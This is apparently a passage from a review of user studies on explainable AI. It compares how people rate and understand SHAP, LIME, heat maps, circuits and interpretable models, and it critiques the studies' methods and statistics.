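Some people who do not develop circuit methods have used explanations based on a model's internal features. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as the participants looked for faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one participant had used steering before, which means turning internal features up or down to change the output. Participants first inspected a list of the features that had contributed most to a prediction, each with a description and example images. They then received sliders for steering.

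Participants had two faults to find in the model. Writing a word on a picture made it name the wrong object, and replacing a man with a woman made it predict a lower-status job. All eight participants corrected both faults with the sliders, including one who had not recognised the first.

Participants' reasons for trusting the explanations changed during the session. Before steering, two expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible. One of them found the explanations "very consistent with what I saw and with the prediction". After steering, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes, and the same participant described steering as "a kind of verification of my hypothesis". Everyone used the sliders second, so practice may have contributed to the change, and Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that both faults were easy to spot.

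In the interviews, seven participants valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions confusing. Only one participant understood what the sliders did to a feature. People could evidently use the tool without understanding it well. However, the participants were not domain experts. The tool also displayed a list of scored features with no connections between them, which makes it more like a SHAP chart of the model's interior than a circuit.

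The best-known study with domain experts comes from chess. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts inside AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who were current or former world champions. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 10*, the researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn from examples and that were rare in human games. The grandmasters solved a set of positions, studied examples of the concepts, then solved new positions, and all four did better on the second set.

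The study had four players, and that summary includes no comparison group, so practice may account for part of the gain. Still, the study suggests that experts can learn from a model's internal concepts when researchers translate them into material the experts already work with. The grandmasters studied chess positions rather than a diagram of the network. They did not learn how AlphaZero combines its concepts to choose a move, which a circuit explanation would have to convey.

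### A protocol for testing readers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes four tasks for measuring whether people understand an explanation of a model's internals:

- **Prediction:** people see the explanation and predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.
- **Identification:** they look at a wrong output and say what caused it.
- **Intervention:** they propose a repair, and researchers check whether it works.
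- **Agreement:** several people explain the same evidence, and researchers measure how far their accounts match.

The first two tasks include a comparison with people who have no explanation. If 70% of predictions are correct with the explanation and 55% without it, the explanation raises accuracy by 15 percentage points. According to the survey, expertise can distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to domain experts, and vice versa.

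Researchers could also use these tasks to compare SHAP, LIME and circuits, which has not yet been done, since none of the tasks depends on the format of the explanation. Sutoyo and colleagues' classifier of issue reports would be a reasonable model to start with, because it is a language model and all three methods can be applied to it. Researchers could train it to rely on the project name "camel", then give different groups of software architects a SHAP display, a LIME display, a labelled circuit or no explanation. The architects would rate clarity and do the first three tasks. Repeating the study with interpretability researchers would show how much the results depend on the reader.

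SHAP and LIME should do well on identification, because both can highlight the word "camel". To justify its extra complexity, a circuit would have to help people with the intervention task by showing them which part of the model to repair.

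## Do ratings depend on the type of model?

A fair comparison of SHAP, LIME and circuits uses a single model, so it can't show whether the type of model affects ratings. Testing that requires ratings of one kind of explanation across several types of model. Such comparisons are rare, because changing the model usually changes other things too.

Strictly, a model's type is its architecture, the structure of its calculation, such as a decision tree, Bayesian network, convolutional network or transformer. Each architecture tends to go with a certain kind of data. Engineers often use collections of trees for tables of measurements and neural networks for photographs, so some readers see scores for named columns and others see coloured regions. Models also differ in accuracy, and readers see more explanations of wrong answers when the model is less accurate. Researchers customarily display each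 architecture in its own way, drawing a small tree as a flowchart, printing a linear model's weights, and laying a heat map over a photograph.

If physicians rated a decision tree's flowchart 4.2 for clarity and a neural network's heat map 3.1, the ratings would not show whether the difference came from the architecture, the data, the accuracy or the display.

### A design that would isolate the architecture

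A hospital could train a logistic regression and a neural network on the same records until both were equally accurate. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. Researchers would then show physicians SHAP charts from both models for the same patients, in the same format, without saying which model each chart came from.

Researchers comparing two models should also choose patients to whom both models give nearly the same risk. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali and Haslhofer, 2023) found that people understood SHAP explanations less well for cases near a model's decision boundary. If one model put a patient's risk at 0.51 and the other at 0.90, the first model's chart might seem less clear only because its prediction was near the boundary.

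The physicians in this design never see the model's architecture, so it can affect their ratings only through the scores. For example, the neural network might spread its reliance over more inputs or give some of them an effect in an unexpected direction. A difference in ratings might then reflect how plausible the explanations seem rather than how clear they are.

The design also removes the logistic regression's main advantage, which is that people can read its weights directly. A hospital choosing between two complete systems would want to see each model with its best display, but the result of that comparison would apply to each model and display together, not to the architectures alone.

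### Ten clinicians in Pavia

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of two models at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Both models predict whether a patient with COVID-19 needs to stay in hospital or can go home. They use the same inputs, including age, breathing problems, two blood tests, other illnesses and five findings from a chest X-ray.

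One model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. It counts as interpretable by design because people can read the diagram itself. The other is a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is too complicated to read.

The researchers explained the boosted model's predictions with SHAP and with AraucanaXAI. AraucanaXAI resembles LIME but fits a small decision tree instead of a linear model, so the reader gets a chain of if-then rules. The SHAP explanations agreed with the model's prediction in all 50 cases, and the trees agreed in 48.

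Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine took part, after watching a training video. Bergomi and colleagues matched them by experience into pairs, with one person from each specialty, and gave every pair ten patients of its own. For each patient, a clinician saw the data and all three explanations in random order, then rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on two statements adapted from Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale:

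- "I find the explanation intuitively understandable."
- "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand."

SHAP got the highest ratings on both statements, and the Bayesian network got the lowest. The two ratings usually rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.45 overall. For the trees, the correlation was weaker among emergency physicians (0.17) and less experienced clinicians (0.27), who apparently could find a tree clear but not useful, or vice versa.

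Clinicians also chose the most suitable explanation for each patient. Infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of cases, while emergency physicians chose SHAP in 44% and the tree in 36%. Clinicians with at least ten years' experience were almost evenly split, choosing SHAP in 48% of cases and the tree in 44%. One emergency physician, thinking aloud during the survey, said he liked the trees because they resembled the flowcharts he already had in mind. But there were only five clinicians in each specialty, each making ten choices, so two with strong preferences could account for the whole 28-point gap between the specialties in how often they chose SHAP.

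Ratings of the Bayesian network differed significantly by specialty and by experience, while ratings of SHAP and the trees did not. The published p-values overstate the certainty of these differences. When a rank test compares five people with five others, the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, even if everyone in one group gives higher ratings than everyone in the other. Two of the published values are below 0.001, apparently because the test treated 100 ratings from ten clinicians as if they came from 100 clinicians.

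Agreement within the pairs was low, with a weighted kappa below 0.4 for every pair and every method, though each kappa is based on only ten patients. Every pair had one emergency physician and one infectious-disease specialist, so we also can't tell whether they disagreed because individual clinicians differ or because the two specialties need different things.

### Agreement with wrong predictions

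On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen cases so that half were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have agreed with 72% of the wrong ones. Agreement tended to rise with years of experience. The three clinicians who were familiar with AI agreed least, in 70% to 80% of cases, while the two who were sceptical of AI agreed in 90%.

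A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had decided about the patient during the pandemic, and the interviews suggest that many of the wrong predictions were borderline cases. Clinicians also saw their five correct predictions first, which may have built trust before they saw the wrong ones.

Bergomi and colleagues warn of over-reliance, but they asked clinicians about agreement only once per patient, after showing all three explanations. The answers can't show which explanation persuaded a clinician, or whether the clinician would have agreed without any. The researchers recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation.

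### Why the model and the explanation cannot be separated

| Model | Its own diagram | SHAP chart | AraucanaXAI tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | lowest ratings | not shown | not shown |
| Gradient boosting | too complicated to show | highest ratings | in between |

SHAP and the trees explained the same model, so the type of model can't explain the difference between their ratings. The Bayesian network's low ratings are harder to interpret. The clinicians may have disliked how the network reaches its predictions or found its diagram confusing. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the training video may not have explained it well enough, and they acknowledge that comparing a readable model with explanations added to an unreadable one introduces a bias.

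Researchers could easily test the missing combinations of model and explanation by applying SHAP and AraucanaXAI to the Bayesian network for the same 50 patients, because both methods can work from a model's outputs alone. If clinicians rated the network's SHAP charts as highly as the boosted model's, the problem would be the network's diagram rather than its architecture.

There is some evidence that the display affects ratings even when the model is readable. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), people rated several explanations of one decision tree. They rated SHAP scores lower than explanations generated from the tree for easy cases, and about the same as those for hard cases. Everyone saw SHAP first, however, which may have affected its ratings.

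### Simple and complex models with the same predictions

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some participants had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. Both groups saw the same apartments, and the two models were equally accurate. After rounding, the models gave the same price for every test apartment but one.

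People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw all eight weights were worst, behind even those who saw none. But seeing the two-input model's weights did not make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates.

The visible weights also made one kind of mistake harder to catch. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. In the fourth experiment, the difference nearly disappeared when people saw a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers had probably distracted people from the apartment.

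In the first experiment, people were more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely. In the second experiment, which repeated the first with lower prices, the difference in confidence was not significant.

These experiments come closer to the isolating design than the Pavia study does, but they varied how much of the model readers saw, and every model was a linear regression. They therefore can't show whether people would understand a neural network less well than a linear regression if both came with the same chart.

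### Twenty explanation methods on several vision models

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that did apply the same methods to different architectures. It introduces PASTA, a collection of ratings covering 20 methods of explaining how models classify images. The images show indoor scenes, historic buildings, animals, cars and other everyday objects. The raters were 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, whom the researchers had trained in deep learning and explanation methods. They did not have to be experts on the subjects of the images.

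Five people rated each explanation by answering six questions on a five-point scale. Four were about whether the explanation matched the rater's own reasons for the answer, deserved trust, was easy to understand, and would make sense to people of different ages and cultures. The other two were about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. For about 21,100 explanations, that makes 633,000 ratings, with each person rating roughly 4,400 explanations. The paper also reports that each person had 147 explanations to rate, which can't be right if the total is correct.

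The longer 2024 version of the paper lists average ratings for every combination of method and model. The table below shows some of them. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. ViT-B is a transformer that divides the image into patches, and CLIP is the image-and-text model from the steering interviews. Unlike SHAP and LIME, the other three methods make heat maps from activity or gradients inside the network.

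| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.50 | 3.58 | 3.55 |
| LIME | 3.21 | 3.55 | 3.35 |
| GradCAM | 3.67 | 3.41 | 3.30 |
| EigenCAM | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.81 |
| FullGrad | 3.86 | 3.16 | not tested |

Kazmierczak and colleagues report a general preference for ResNet50, which averaged 3.65 for ease of understanding across the 13 methods tested on both networks, compared with 3.34 for ViT-B. But SHAP and LIME both scored higher on ViT-B. The architecture mattered most for methods that use the network's internal activity. The researchers suggest that these methods may favour ResNet50 because it played a large part in their development. FullGrad was among the two clearest methods on ResNet50 but among the least clear on ViT-B, so a ranking of methods from one architecture may not hold for another.

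The gap between the ratings of SHAP and LIME also depends on the model. People rated SHAP higher than LIME by 0.29 points on ResNet50, 0.20 on CLIP and only 0.03 on ViT-B.

The models still differed in ways other than architecture. Their accuracy varied, with CLIP doing poorly on the historic buildings, and CLIP had also learned from different data. Each image came with only 21 of the 46 possible combinations of method and model. Raters saw the model's prediction beside the explanation, so a wrong prediction could easily have lowered their rating of a readable heat map.

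Part of the gap between architectures may reflect plausibility, or how well an explanation agrees with the rater's own reasons. For FullGrad, ease of understanding was 0.70 points lower on ViT-B than on ResNet50, while this agreement was 1.22 points lower. The ratings are also a poor guide to faithfulness, which the researchers measured by altering parts of the image and recording how much the model's confidence changed. The correlation between ease of understanding and their main faithfulness measure was only 0.035.

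### Concept lists and larger models

PASTA also includes models that first detect named concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak", and then use them to choose an answer. Their explanations are lists of concepts rather than heat maps. Raters generally preferred heat maps, but again the two formats were used with different kinds of model. On two of the concept models, people rated SHAP explanations 3.53 and 3.46 on average for ease of understanding, almost the same as SHAP heat maps. The general preference for heat maps is therefore a poor guide to how people will rate SHAP in either format.

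Kazmierczak and colleagues also conclude, from predicted ratings, that larger models have a negative effect on explanations. They trained a program to predict raters' answers and applied it to explanations of four sizes of CLIP. Predicted scores fell with size for heat maps made from internal activity, but not for SHAP or LIME. The program predicted how well an explanation would match a rater's own reasons, and its predictions correlated with people's answers at about 0.5 on new images and methods. For ease of understanding, the correlation was only about 0.25. No person rated the explanations of the four CLIP models, so the effect of size on clarity is still untested.

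### Single units in larger and newer networks

Researchers have tested how well people understand single units in many more models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task described earlier, in which people pick which of two new images activates a unit more strongly. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models.

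Larger models might be expected to do better because they have more units, so each one might need to represent fewer unrelated things. More training data might also help, because models that learn from more images make more human-like decisions. The models tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable numbers, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. In two pairs, the models had nearly the same architecture, but one was trained on about 1 million images and the other on 400 million.

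When people saw real images as examples, they were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not significant. They were no more accurate for models with more units or more training data. They did slightly worse with the newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, than with GoogLeNet, the oldest.

The 80% accuracy also depended on an easy test that used the most extreme images. When the researchers repeated the test on two models with new images that activated the unit a little less strongly, accuracy fell sharply. People had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most, but not how it behaves in general.

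In a follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images. They first checked its scores against the earlier participants' answers, and the two correlated at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units. They also used the program to select easy and hard units that nobody had tested, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the selections.

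The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models, including transformers, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate models tended to have less recognisable units, with a correlation of −0.54. Architecture and accuracy vary together in this comparison, but the researchers also followed a single ResNet-50 through training. Its score peaked at about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. They tentatively suggest that a network first learns simple things, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complicated patterns.

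These results may not carry over to language models, a question that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel leave to future work. One reason for caution is their exploratory test on vision models, in which sparse autoencoders did not produce consistently more recognisable units than the original network, unlike in the language model that Anthropic's team rated. Existing ratings of language-model features can't replace a proper comparison of architectures, because each study had its own raters and scoring rules.

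### How far a ranking of model types can go

Ratings give little support to the common belief that people find simpler models clearer. In the Pavia study, the model that was interpretable by design was rated lowest. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes an earlier study of public-policy models, in which people found a black-box model just as explainable as a linear regression and a decision tree, possibly because the regression and the tree gave them too much information. Neither result shows that complex models are clearer, because the display changed along with the model in the Pavia study, and the amount of information seems to have differed in the policy study.

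Some narrower rankings have better support. Most heat-map methods that use a network's internal activity were easier to understand on ResNet50 than on ViT-B, at least for trained raters looking at ordinary images. Single units were no easier to recognise in large, recent vision models than in GoogLeNet. We can't yet rank models by how clear their SHAP charts of patient records are, because Bergomi and colleagues showed clinicians these charts for only one of their two models.

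## Tests of understanding set beside ratings

A clarity rating records how well people think they understand an explanation. Researchers can check whether people are right by testing simulatability, which means asking them to predict the model's outputs and marking each prediction right or wrong.

### How a simulatability test works

The standard version, forward simulation, has four steps:

1. People study some inputs, the model's output for each, and an explanation of each output.
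2. The researchers take the explanations away.
3. People predict the model's outputs for new inputs.
4. The researchers compare their accuracy with that of people who studied the same inputs and outputs without explanations.

The comparison group is needed because people learn a lot from examples alone.

Researchers remove the explanations during the test because many of them reveal the model's output. A LIME display often includes the model's predicted probability, so someone who sees "default: 0.85" beside a loan application can predict the output without understanding anything about the model. Even with the number hidden, people can guess the output if most of the long bars point towards "default". In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine a method whose explanations contain only the model's prediction. People would get a perfect score with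 it and learn nothing about how the model works.

In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of the input. The explanation can stay on the screen while they predict, because it is about the original input, whose output they have already seen.

People can also do well at predicting a model's outputs by answering the questions themselves. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the right answers will predict 90% of its outputs without understanding how it works. Careful researchers therefore choose test cases so that the model is wrong in half of them.

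### An early test that also collected ratings

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network in the study classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The students first predicted the model's outputs without explanations, then with them, in both forward and counterfactual tests. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. The study covered LIME, Anchor (a short rule that nearly guarantees the output), Prototype (the most similar known case), Decision Boundary (a series of small changes that reverses the output) and a composite of all four.

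| Method | Reviews: change in accuracy | Reviews: rating | Records: change in accuracy | Records: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.78 | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | 3.86 | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.45 | +1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.47 | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Without explanations, the students were correct about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for records. LIME's gain on the records is the only statistically significant change in the table. The 95% intervals extend about 9 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

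LIME's gain is uncertain. Two of Hase and Bansal's 20 overlapping comparisons were significant, and one would be expected by chance. Colin and colleagues also object that the students always made predictions without explanations before making them with explanations, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

The composite received the second-highest rating on both reviews and records, but it raised accuracy on the records by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal also checked whether individual students predicted better after explanations they had rated highly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for records.

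According to the abstract, ratings were not found to predict how helpful explanations are. This does not prove there is no association, as stated in the results section. At the upper ends of those ranges, ratings would be quite useful. If accuracy rose 5 points with each rating step, explanations rated 3 and 6 would differ by about 15 points, more than any gain in the table.

One test item shows how a clear explanation can fail to help. The model had classified a review of a "bittersweet film" as positive, and the students had to predict its output after several words had changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The new output was negative. Anchor's whole explanation was that the review contained "bittersweet". This rule is very easy to understand, but it doesn't apply to reviews without that word.

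Forward tests also strain memory, and some students struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduces this problem by alternating between studying and testing. Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training examples during the test.

### Predicting the AI or making the decision

People use most AI systems to help make their own decisions, and predicting a system's output is only a stand-in for that task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared the two tasks using photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients, and was right three times in four. It explained its answer with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

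In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer about a meal's fat content while looking at its explanation, which either showed similar meals or listed ingredients. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62% said they would prefer the AI that showed similar meals. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations. Here 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more, rating it 3.68 out of 5 compared with 3.44 for the other AI.

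| Correct decisions | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| When the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People caught more of the AI's mistakes with the explanation they liked less. The preferred explanation lowered their overall accuracy only slightly, because the AI was usually right. When the figures in the table are weighted by how often the AI was right, people made 74% of decisions correctly with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. If the AI were wrong half the time, the gap would be 6 points.

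Buçinca and colleagues think preferences reversed because the tasks required different amounts of attention. People had to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, so they preferred the kind that took less effort. People making their own decisions could accept the AI's advice and skip the explanation. Eleven people who thought aloud while deciding behaved more like those predicting the AI's answer, and eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay more attention.

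The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. However, they wrote the explanations for a simulated AI, so the study says nothing directly about SHAP or LIME. It also compares group averages, which can't show whether the particular people who preferred ingredient lists were the ones who missed the AI's mistakes. (The next section covers experts' decisions on real cases.)

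### Can a faithfulness score replace the test?

Researchers who don't want to rely on ratings often compute a faithfulness score instead, which requires no participants. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online to find out whether such scores predict how much an explanation helps. They used three pairs of image categories:

- huskies and wolves, which the model told apart by the background
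- leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't distinguish by shape
- kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some saw heat maps while studying, and others saw none. A control group saw maps unrelated to the model, which marked whatever stands out in a picture. This control tests whether any coloured map helps by making people look harder.

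The measure of usefulness is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

In the last round with huskies and wolves, people who had studied GradCAM maps were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without maps, so the utility was 84.1 / 62.9 = 1.34. The table combines all three rounds.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
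|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Only SmoothGrad gave a significant benefit for both the dogs and the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. The researchers scored faithfulness by blanking out the pixels each map marked as most important and measuring how far the model's confidence fell. The more faithful maps were not more useful, and some of the least useful scored among the best for faithfulness. With only six methods, this is fairly weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict, but it is a good reason not to use one as a measure of the other.

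Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed for the foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the model, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, a bright patch over an ear doesn't show whether the model responded to the ear's length, colour or shape. People need that detail to predict the model's answer when two animals look alike in the marked region. The measured similarity of the marked regions is consistent with this explanation, but three pairs of categories are too few to rule out others.

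### SHAP and LIME for house prices

Jalali and Haslhofer, with two colleagues, compared LIME and SHAP directly. Their neural network used five inputs to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high in price. Of the 46 participants, all with experience in data science or machine learning, 24 saw LIME explanations and 22 saw SHAP. The researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about labels such as "crime rate". Hiding the labels kept participants from judging explanations by how plausible they seemed, but real users would see the labels.

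Participants studied explanations of a model's predictions for three homes, then answered questions about how the inputs would affect its predictions for two others. They earned two points for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Participants averaged 13.73 points with SHAP and 11.42 with LIME, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

| Home in the test | SHAP | LIME |
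|---|---|---|
| Far from the decision boundary | 8.18 | 5.42 |
| Near the decision boundary | 5.55 | 6.00 |

SHAP's drop near the boundary was statistically significant, but each row describes a single home. The second home may have been harder for some other reason, so the test needs repeating with many homes at each distance.

The study also asked 20 participants which of the two homes had been harder. Fifteen chose the first, and one of them said the displays had become clear by the second. But none of the fifteen had answered the questions about the second home correctly. They had apparently become more comfortable with the charts without learning to read them properly.

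Predicting the model's price class was harder still. SHAP users got 15 of 44 predictions right and LIME users 20 of 48, while random guessing among the three classes would get about a third right. After seeing further explanations, including some of the model's mistakes, SHAP users got 23 right and LIME users 31. Part of this improvement may have come from practice, because the test homes were the same. The study also had no group that saw no explanations, so it can't show how much either method helped.

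Participants' comments suggest why they struggled. SHAP's charts changed scale from home to home, so a tiny contribution could appear as a long bar. LIME's charts gave a range for each input instead of its exact value. Many participants were confused when two homes in the same price class had different ranges for the same input.

### Perceived and tested understanding of cancer risk

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested people's understanding and asked the same people to rate it. They explained QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. They compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that resets one input to a healthy person's value and records how far the predicted risk falls.

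In the two-input example from the first section, the risk is 0.60 with both inputs, 0.35 with A alone and 0.30 with B alone. Occlusion-1 scores each input by how much the risk falls when it is removed, which gives A 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 and B 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25. These scores have a plain meaning, unlike SHAP's averages of 0.225 and 0.175, but they add up to 0.55, more than the 0.40 rise they explain. Likewise, for one invented patient with a 31.9% risk of cancer, difficulty swallowing scored about 31 points and age about 29.

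Participants rated how well they understood each explanation on a scale from 0 to 10. Rago and colleagues showed SHAP only as a chart, because they saw no fair way to put its averages into simple sentences.

| Perceived understanding | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

Members of the public felt they understood Occlusion-1 better as text than as a chart, and they rated the Occlusion-1 and SHAP charts about the same. They therefore seem to prefer the text format rather than the simpler method. Students rated both Occlusion-1 formats higher than SHAP on average, but only the difference between the text and SHAP was significant.

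To test comprehension, the researchers asked which of four definitions described the percentages in the explanation, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their estimates work out to about 32% correct for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 among the public, and 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1 among the students. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and neither group did significantly better with one method than with the other.

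Nevertheless, 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important input in at least three of four cases. They could pick out the longest bar but not say what its length meant. Rago and colleagues concede that the definitions may have been too hard to tell apart, which would hide real differences in understanding. An easier question might have asked what would happen to the risk if the patient stopped smoking.

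### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues compared LIME with GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, a method that tends to highlight edges. The 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, each saw one kind of map. For each of 12 image categories, they looked at three pictures with their maps, estimated the model's accuracy for that category, and judged which of six more pictures the model would classify correctly. They then filled in Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale.

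| | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about further pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three groups, but GradCAM users estimated accuracy better than the other two groups and made fewer wrong judgements than LIME users. Kares and colleagues conclude that the ratings and the tests give different results. However, the average ratings put the methods in the same order as the tests did. The ratings may have been too coarse to detect the small difference in performance.

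Another self-report was more misleading. After two practice rounds, 96% of participants agreed that they understood well how to use the maps to evaluate a model. They then misjudged more than a third of the pictures. The study had no group without maps, so we don't know whether the maps improved these judgements.

Yet another method, Guided Backpropagation, came first on four of the seven mathematical scores. These included one of the three measures of faithfulness, where it led by a wide margin. Several scores were even associated with worse estimates of accuracy, which supports Colin and colleagues' doubts about using such scores in place of people.

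Clinicians did much better in a study of a sepsis test authorised by the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (Watson, Staples and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians, half of them nurses, each looked at eight real cases with and without SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and reported in all 240 that SHAP had improved their understanding of the algorithm. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP.

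This is good evidence that clinicians can read this display, and it shows that Rago and colleagues' results don't apply to every SHAP chart. But reading a value for the patient on the screen is easier than defining it or predicting the result for another patient. The clinicians also reported better understanding in every assessment, including the five where they misread the values, so their ratings can't be used to identify who misunderstood.

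The 240 answers came from only 30 people, so the published interval of 99% to 100% for reported improvement is too narrow. Counting people instead of answers gives a range of 88% to 100%. Watson and several co-authors also worked on *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, which introduced a test called the Sepsis ImmunoScore. A repeat of the study by researchers who had no part in developing such tests would be useful.

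### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they can explain how something works until they try, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments by Rozenblit and Keil. Participants rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers, wrote step-by-step explanations of a few, answered a question about the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again and gave lower scores. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures, and later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

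People overestimate their understanding partly because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* explains. They also mistake being able to name a system's parts for understanding how those parts interact. This second mistake is easy to make with SHAP charts because they give every input a name and a single number.

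In the two-input model, a reader who sees on the chart that A contributed 0.225 may expect A alone to raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.425. The model's output for A alone is 0.35, because much of A's effect depends on B. The chart is correct and easy to read, but it leaves out the interaction that the reader would need for this prediction. Asking readers to predict the output for A alone would reveal this mistake, which a question about the chart's clarity would not detect.

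Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied whether people without technical training overestimate how well they understand a model. Participants played private lenders who saw 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default and SHAP values shown as shading in a table. Forty took part with a researcher present and 107 online. Participants rated their understanding of the model lower after the researchers tested that understanding.

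A fall like this could have other causes, since hard questions can lower the confidence even of someone who understands quite well. But *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports a similar overestimate of understanding without relying on a second rating. People who saw Shapley explanations thought they could generalise to other cases better than their test scores showed. They also wrongly believed they knew enough to change an input and get the outcome they wanted.

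### What ratings are still good for

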